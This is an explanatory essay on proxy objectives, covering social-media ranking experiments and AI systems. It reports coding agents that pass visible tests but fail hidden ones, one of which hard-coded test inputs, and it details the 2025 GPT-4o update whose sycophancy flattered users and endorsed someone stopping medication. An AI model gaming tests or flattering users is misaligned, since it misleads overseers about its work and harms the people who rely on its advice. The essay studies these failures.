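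Software makes such comparisons easier because developers can hide some of the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every task had a reference program that passed both sets, so the intended result was achievable. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the largest shortfalls on the hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler.

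*Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, because the agent may have made a mistake. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, weaker models had larger shortfalls, which would fit either explanation. The user gets a bad program in both cases, but the failure is due to the objective only if optimising for the visible tests caused it.

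Optimising a proxy doesn't always reduce performance on the intended objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a decline in a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model's answers had more citations and more legal jargon. A rising proxy score therefore isn't enough to tell whether a particular system's performance on the intended objective has started to fall.

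Keeping the proxy accurate is also difficult. In one set-up in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating the proxy made it accurate again, but the model over-optimised it within 200 training steps every time. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-reward experiment with a much larger stand-in. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *M* limits the gain, more optimisation doesn't help, and extra data helps slowly. Taken at face value, the formula implies that increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences.

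### Conditions for an estimate

To estimate what the intended objective would have produced, an investigator needs the following:

1. **A definite alternative.** "A feed that serves people better" is too vague to simulate, but "rank videos by predicted star rating" is not.
2. **A separate measure of the intended outcome.** It can be imperfect, like a count of illnesses, but optimising the proxy must not corrupt it in the way that training corrupted people's judgements of programs.
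3. **Evidence about the alternative's choices.** Either someone runs the alternative, or the old system sometimes made the same choices with known probabilities. Obermeyer and colleagues could calculate who would have been selected without this, but not how those patients would have fared.
4. **Limited effects between people.** Otherwise, the test has to cover whole groups of people who influence one another.
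5. **A question about averages.** Even an ideal experiment doesn't reveal both of one person's potential outcomes.

Laboratory researchers can meet these conditions by choosing tasks that have answers. The company behind the video feed could meet the first three if it surveyed a random sample of users, occasionally showed videos that its ranking would have passed over, and logged the probability of each choice. It would have to start before anyone complained, because it can't add random choices to past logs. Users and regulators can't create these records, so their ability to estimate the loss depends largely on what the company decided to record.

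## Experiments that compare ranking objectives on social media

One way to get the missing comparison is to run the alternative feed. Companies and researchers have done this on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (Twitter until July 2023) by giving randomly chosen users different feeds and comparing the outcomes. Most of these trials measured political content and attitudes. Only a few asked users whether they valued what they saw, so the results are often better evidence about a public objective than about whether users spent their time well.

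The usual alternative is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. It is easy to build, but it doesn't represent the intended objective, since the newest post isn't always the one most worth reading. Even if a ranked feed does no worse than a chronological one, both could fall well short of a feed built around what users value.

### Chronological order as the alternative

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. The baseline is the previous version of the service, and people in the chronological group had never had a ranked timeline.

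The researchers measured how much ranking amplified the tweets of 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

An amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the tweets' reach. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, for example, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. But when Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification.

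These results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach the same 10% of users with chronological feeds, and ranking doubles each politician's reach to 20%. Their party's reach then doubles to 20% if the two audiences are still identical, but rises to 40% if they no longer overlap.

Amplification shows whose posts reach more people under ranking, but not whether anyone is worse off. Calling the Canadian difference a harm requires a view about how much reach each party ought to have. Chronological order doesn't provide one, since it favours accounts that post often.

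Guess and colleagues (2023) measured attitudes as well as content in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*. Working with Meta, they gave randomly chosen participants on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, while the others kept the normal algorithm. The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. It drastically reduced time on Facebook and Instagram, and people spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, according to Fortune (2023). The trial therefore compared the usual mix of apps with a mix containing less Facebook or Instagram, which is what a user would face in practice.

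A companion trial changed which sources people saw instead of the order of posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users during the same election. These users saw less uncivil language, but none of the eight attitude measures changed detectably.

A chronological timeline can also be worse than an algorithmic one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) tracked Twitter users for three weeks and randomly restricted each user to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline in the second week. The algorithmic timeline showed less news, but that news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. Users' overall perceptions of the platform hardly changed.

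### The dispute over Facebook's control group

Guess and colleagues also reported that the proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This comparison doesn't show whether the normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, because the control group had an emergency version of the algorithmic feed for part of the trial. During the trial, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

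The public knows little about what Meta changed. A leaked memo from the congressional investigation of the attack on the US Capitol describes only 12 of the 63 measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*. Some measures reduced a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the probability the system assigned to it being hate speech or incitement. A post rated 70% likely to be incitement would have lost 70% of its distribution.

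Bagchi and colleagues estimated the combined effect from a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% during a period that overlapped with the trial. They conclude that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference, and that some of the trial's other results might not replicate either.

A rough calculation suggests that the algorithm would still have an advantage without the emergency changes, but a smaller one. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59.1. If the emergency changes cut that figure by 24% throughout the trial, it would have been about 78 without them, or 22% below the chronological feed. This probably overcorrects, because the drop began only around 3 November, but Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election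 misinformation may have hidden part of the drop. The two teams also define "untrustworthy" differently, one by reports against the accounts that posted the content and the other by ratings of news outlets.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might have given different results. As Bagchi and colleagues quote it, this caveat concerns the choice of chronological order as the alternative to Facebook's usual algorithm. It doesn't address the objection that the usual algorithm itself changed.

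*Science*, which published the trial, printed the criticism with an editorial titled "Context matters in social media". Journals often only attach such criticism to the paper, but the editors wanted a more prominent caveat, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The result on polarisation is also harder to interpret. If the emergency feed was less divisive than the normal one, replacing it had less potential to reduce polarisation. The trial is still good evidence about the effects of replacing Facebook's late-2020 feed with a chronological one, but it is weaker evidence about replacing the feed Facebook ran in ordinary months.

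### Switching an algorithm on and off

A trial on X suggests another reason why chronological feeds might change attitudes so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for an average of seven weeks in summer 2023. They didn't need the company's help because X already let users choose between the feeds. They paid participants to keep to the assigned setting, and 4,965 completed the trial.

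Before the trial, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
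| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. For example, people who got the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off did not move views in the opposite direction.

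Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. Users who got the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so some of the algorithm's influence remains after a user turns it off. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who never switched.

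According to Fortune, David Lazer, who worked on the Meta studies, thinks Facebook users look for content that matches their views and the algorithms help them find it. The trial on X complicates this interpretation, because earlier ranking may partly shape people's inclinations, or at least which accounts they choose to follow.

It also separates two counterfactuals that are easy to confuse: what would happen if the company switched the algorithm off now, and what would have happened if people had never had it. A claim that the algorithm has harmed someone depends on the second. For a person who has used the feed for ten years, a chronological trial measures only the effect of stopping.

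The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. People had chosen their original settings themselves, so those who started with the chronological feed may have reacted differently for other reasons. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality. A shift towards conservative views is also not a harm in itself. People who hold those views might call it an improvement, and the trial found no effect on well-being.

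### Ranking by what users say they want

A simulation on Twitter came closer to testing the intended objective. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 US users over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, saying how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

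Users preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations overall, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. This is roughly what an objective failure would look like, with a large gain on the proxy and little or no gain in what users say they value. It would be a mild failure, because the average rating rose slightly.

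Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and it made users happier.

Almost all of the drop in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Serving users' stated wishes may therefore work against a public objective such as exposing people to opposing views. In the simulation, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

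Nobody used this feed. It was also bound to score higher on stated preference, because the researchers ranked the tweets by the same answers they used to measure it, so the informative results are those for anger, partisanship and hostility. The pool contained only twenty tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. The simulation couldn't include tweets that appeared in neither list, even if users would have loved them. The comparison therefore shows that Twitter could have done better even with these twenty tweets, but not how well it could have done with all available tweets.

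### Feeds that researchers redesigned

Browser extensions also let researchers change people's real feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe an extension that intercepted posts from X before they reached the user's screen. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. If a post expressed at least four, the extension could move it down the feed.

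The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with an unchanged feed for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in an experiment that reduced exposure to hostile posts and 529 in one that increased it, each with its own control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. People who saw fewer also felt less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. They also found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes.

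The first of these experiments compares X's existing feed, the baseline, with the same feed after one kind of post is ranked lower. The change is modest, but X could clearly have made it. The experiment targeted only the posts that the researchers suspected of causing the problem, whereas Guess and colleagues' chronological feed changed nearly everything about the ranking and did not change polarisation.

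Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this approach for longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, they assigned 9,386 desktop users in the United States to the platforms' default ranking or to one of five alternatives, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The alternatives were:

- moving up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion and reasoning
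- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties
- adding news from credible outlets with varied political leanings

On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, so one result at this level of significance could easily be due to chance. But all five estimates pointed in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size, so chance is a less likely explanation.

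The new feeds lowered users' ratings of their recent experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the two that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. These two feeds look worse than the ones they replaced if the intended objective is what users judge worth their time. But the feed with added news looks better if the objective includes reducing hostility between parties, since it was one of only two feeds that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. The trial can't determine which comparison matters more.

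A company might argue that it can't afford a feed that is better for society because people would use it less, so the effects on time spent help show whether such a feed is a feasible alternative. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These results suggest that the drop in use can be small and that X, at least on desktop computers, was not maximising time spent. However, minutes are only a rough guide to revenue, and most people use social media on their phones, where the extension couldn't work.

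### Leaving the platform

Deactivation trials come closest to a baseline of no service. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first week. About 35,000 people took part, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025).

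The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and the longer break from Instagram by 0.041. An effect of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A trial during the 2022 French presidential election also found a slight improvement in well-being. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines this trial with earlier deactivation studies and reports an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

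On this measure, Facebook's users were slightly worse off with the service than without it. The invented figures for the video feed were based on the opposite assumption, that even a badly aimed feed is better than none. But mood is only part of what people get from a platform. Using Facebook also increased people's political knowledge, as the title of the French study indicates, so people also lose something by leaving.

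Deactivation removes the whole service, including messages, groups and photographs from friends, so it can't show how much of the effect is due to ranking. It also removes the service for one person while their friends stay, which differs from a world where nobody has it. Allcott and colleagues' control group had also left for a week, so the estimate covers the effect of five more weeks away rather than of living without Facebook.

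Deactivating an account has sometimes had political effects that switching to a chronological feed has not. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. They suggest that this may be because people who leave stop seeing the accounts they follow, while people who switch to a chronological feed still see them.

### Short trials and small groups

Most of these trials lasted between a week and three months. Piccardi and colleagues estimated that the effects they found were equivalent to about three years of change in Americans' feelings about the other party. Their trial was large enough to reliably detect effects of about 2 degrees. It would probably have missed an effect a third that size, which could still matter a lot if it continued for years. A finding of "no significant effect" after a few weeks therefore doesn't rule out harms that develop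 slowly. Stray and colleagues' six-month trial is an improvement, since they report that users generally take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

Longer trials don't remove the problem of small treated groups. Twitter's chronological group lasted for years, but its members still saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds, which Huszár and colleagues say probably made the measured differences too small. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation if a whole platform adopted one of their feeds, because creators would have a reason to be more constructive, but their design couldn't test this.

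*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials of individuals are much better suited to studying individual outcomes, such as mood, than outcomes that arise from people influencing one another, such as the polarisation of a society. On this view, even a perfect trial of 10,000 people would not measure the society-wide effects that concern critics of social media.

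The participants were also not typical of social media users. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the final survey had 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, so the comparison between feeds is probably sound, but it covers only people willing to let researchers monitor their browsing.

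### Who controls the experiment

Companies can run larger trials with better data, but they also control much of the evidence. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses a more recent paper from the 2020 collaboration with Meta. Twelve of that paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and all the measurements came from the company's own systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator had called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model for future research.

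A platform's control over definitions matters as much as its control over access. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that outsiders can't properly replicate or review a study that relies on a platform's own classifiers and categories. If a company decides what counts as untrustworthy, it partly decides how well its feed compares with the alternative.

A platform can also change the baseline without anyone outside the company knowing. Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but, as Bagchi and colleagues point out, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew researchers were studying it could improve its feed during the study. Independent trials have the same weakness. Gauthier and colleagues couldn't know whether X changed its algorithm during their seven-week trial. Even Twitter's long-running experiment didn't have a fixed comparison,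 because the company used the differences between the groups to improve the ranked feed.

Browser extensions make researchers less dependent on companies. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) presents Piccardi and colleagues' method as a way to run experiments without the platforms, which rarely agree to collaborate. But an extension has few posts to choose from. The one used by Stray and colleagues started with the 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected, and could add only what the researchers found elsewhere. Researchers would still need the company's cooperation to test a feed that picks what users would value most from everything on the platform.

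## Conversational AI: when a previous version supplies the comparison

Companies regularly replace the model behind a chatbot, so users can compare the new version with the one they had the week before. In April 2025, this comparison helped expose a faulty objective within days of OpenAI updating GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

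### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. The model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, as well as whether users like the response.

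The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good before the release. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare versions by giving some users the new one, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which no test in the release process tracked. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

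The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They measured thumbs ratings, preferences between paired responses, and usage. OpenAI had just added thumbs ratings as a training reward, so it was checking the model partly against the proxy it had optimised. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed at the time that users prefer flattering answers in side-by-side tests but hate flattery when it is everywhere.

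The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. One user told the chatbot that they had stopped taking medication in favour of a spiritual journey, and it replied, "I'm so proud of you and I respect your journey", according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up'*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

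The reward signals may not be the whole explanation. According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would help to separate the causes, but OpenAI does not mention doing this in either of its accounts.

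### Why people noticed so quickly

The model was doing what its training rewarded, so it hadn't broken the way a server does. But unlike the video feed, ChatGPT had a recent version with normal behaviour that OpenAI could compare it with and return to. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's second account reminded him of a good outage post-mortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025).

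About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and could quote its replies, which also made the problem easier to recognise. People can easily understand a fawning answer from one screenshot, but they learn very little about how videos are ranked from a screenshot of one recommendation.

People didn't have to argue about the intended objective either, because OpenAI had written it down. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". If the European Commission's draft standard of performing "as intended" applied to ChatGPT, a critic could cite the Model Spec to argue that the model had malfunctioned.

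Two versions of a chatbot are also easier to compare than two versions of a feed, because anyone with access to both chatbots can send them the same message and read the replies side by side. The comparison gets harder as a conversation continues, because what the user writes next depends on the last reply. It also doesn't show what would have happened to the user, since the person who had stopped taking medication might have ignored a more cautious answer.

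### What the rollback left in place

The previous version was a convenient baseline, but OpenAI had trained it on proxies too. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, but OpenAI rolled it back only one version.

There are also allegations of serious harm before the update. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569*, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his religious delusions for weeks in March 2025 before he attempted suicide. If that is right, comparing the April version with the March one would show only the added sycophancy and miss the problem both versions shared.

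A newer model can also serve as the baseline. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers from City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots in simulated psychosis scenarios. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini often reinforced the delusions, while Claude and OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 responded more safely. This is good evidence that a chatbot can do better than GPT-4o did, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI could have built such a chatbot in April 2025.

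### The same change spread over a year

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on conversations in which the user is in the wrong. The chatbot sides with the user in 50% of them, and an update raises this to 62%. With about 265 test conversations per version, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If 12 monthly updates each added one percentage point instead, the company would need about 39,000 conversations per version to detect a single month's change equally reliably. A large company could collect that many, but it might think one point too small to justify delaying a release. By the end of the year, users would have the same chatbot as after the sudden update, without an obvious change in any single week. The company could still find the full 12-point change by testing the latest version against the one from a year earlier.

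If the chatbot had sided with these users 62% of the time since its first release, no older version would help. The company would need an outside standard, such as how often people side with the same users.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. A sycophancy evaluation could catch a gradual change if OpenAI sets a fixed limit. If each model only has to be about as good as the last, sycophancy could increase slowly without any model failing the evaluation.

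### What the incident databases recorded

The AI Incident Database doesn't seem to have recorded the April update as an incident, though the update should have been an easy case if incident databases detect objective failures mainly when those failures change abruptly. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for April and May 2025 lists every incident number the database added in those months, from 1008 to 1090, and the update is not among them. It is also missing from the database's *GPT-4o* page as of early December 2026, although that page would omit an entry that editors filed only under ChatGPT or OpenAI.

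The page does list alleged harms to particular people, including several deaths that led to lawsuits. Incident 1106 combines reports from March to June 2025 about chatbots that allegedly reinforced users' delusions. That period starts before the update and ends after the rollback, and the entry has a single date, 13 June, so it can't show whether the update made such cases more common.

The database's current rules would exclude much of what users complained about in April. Atherton and McGregor say that an incorrect chatbot answer nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error, not an incident. A screenshot of absurd praise would probably not count as an incident either, unless someone acted on the praise and came to harm.

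However, the database includes another abrupt change from that spring. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. Readers could tell from a single answer that something was wrong, without knowing how Grok had behaved previously. These few cases suggest that inclusion in the database depends more on conspicuous outputs and identifiable victims than on whether a system has changed.

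A steady failure can still enter a database if researchers measure it and journalists report the results. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, is *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026). It describes excessive agreement as a systemic problem across several chatbots. Studies from MIT and Stanford, rather than a sudden change in any model, prompted the entry.

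### Experiments on sycophantic advice

An outside standard can reveal sycophancy that has been there all along. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the responses of 11 models with those of people. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

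Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such responses affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users thought they were in the wrong, and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the third, they discussed a real dispute of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on two seven-point scales.

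| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In their messages to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of participants in the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the system again, so their approval would have been a poor guide to these effects.

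The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, and its sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. But the results of this experiment are also the hardest to interpret as harm. In the imagined disputes, there was a consensus that the participant was in the wrong. The real disputes were deliberately ambiguous, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study, and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

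The experiments compare approval with disapproval, since the non-sycophantic replies told people they were wrong. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the measured difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic, rather than from approval making them less so. Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical approval may leave people worse off than not asking for advice at all, but the experiments can't test this because every group received advice.

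The chats also lasted only eight rounds. They are good evidence that a single conversation can change what people intend to do, but not that months of flattery damage their relationships. The effects could build up with repeated use, or people could learn to discount the praise.

### A month of using ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial before the April update. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

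People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. Someone who had a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more, so this result doesn't show that extra use caused the worse outcomes.

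The random assignment gives better evidence about the design of the chatbot. For the same amount of daily use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. But the design also affected how long people talked, with an average of 6.16 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.35 for text. Adjusting for time removes from the comparison any harm that a design does by keeping people talking, which is the harm one would worry about in a system optimised for engagement. To measure that harm, the researchers would have to compare the groups without the adjustment.

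Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot to serve as a baseline, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. It also had no baseline for sycophancy, because every group used GPT-4o and no condition varied how readily the model agreed with people.

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial provides reasonable evidence about light, everyday use over a month, but little about people who spend weeks in long conversations with a chatbot that confirms their delusions.

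## How user choice complicates the judgement of harm

Every day, people choose to open video feeds and ask chatbots whether they were right in an argument, and they often rate the results highly. A company can therefore tell its critics that it is only giving people what they want.

That reply treats a user's choice as evidence of what the user wants. But a system's output can also change what users choose, and those choices affect what happens to them.

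### What watching shows about wanting

Revealed preference is the economic idea that people's choices show what they want. A company relies on this idea when it treats minutes watched as a measure of value. Reflective preferences are what people would choose for themselves if they decided calmly, for instance a day in advance. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the difference with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

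Their model applies this to a feed that shows one item after another. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability *p*, a video appeals to the impulsive side, and the user watches the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides. While it is still interested, it gets an average value *v* from each video, and after each one it stays interested with probability *q*. Every video also costs the user *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The expected number of videos in a session, *T*, and the expected net value to the reflective side, *S*, are:

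*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the user wanted to watch. The second covers those they watched after losing interest, which bring no value and a loss of *W* each. If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows examples with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Net value |
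|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

People watch eight videos per session on both of the middle feeds, so a company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart, although one is worth four times as much as the other. If the company could change only *p*, it would end up with the feed in the last row. Any further increase would make users quit, which would baffle a company that had seen engagement rise with every previous change.

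Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company in this model wants to maximise its users' well-being and goes wrong only because it infers their preferences from their behaviour. They also show that appealing to impulse isn't always bad. If the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also more enjoyable, value can rise with *p* before it falls. Sessions can also be too long without any impulse, as when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because the feed didn't offer a short one.

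Users in the model correctly foresee how long they will get stuck, so on average they never do worse than they would with no service. They are worse off only compared with a better feed. Real users could do worse than they would with no service if they misjudge how long they will stay, or if other people's use of a platform means they would lose out by leaving.

### Paying for a limit

People will pay to restrict their own future use of social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They gave some participants, chosen at random, a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most users couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it.

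Nobody paid participants to limit their app use, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept those limits until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting tool. Their willingness to pay suggests that some of their time on the apps did not reflect a considered preference.

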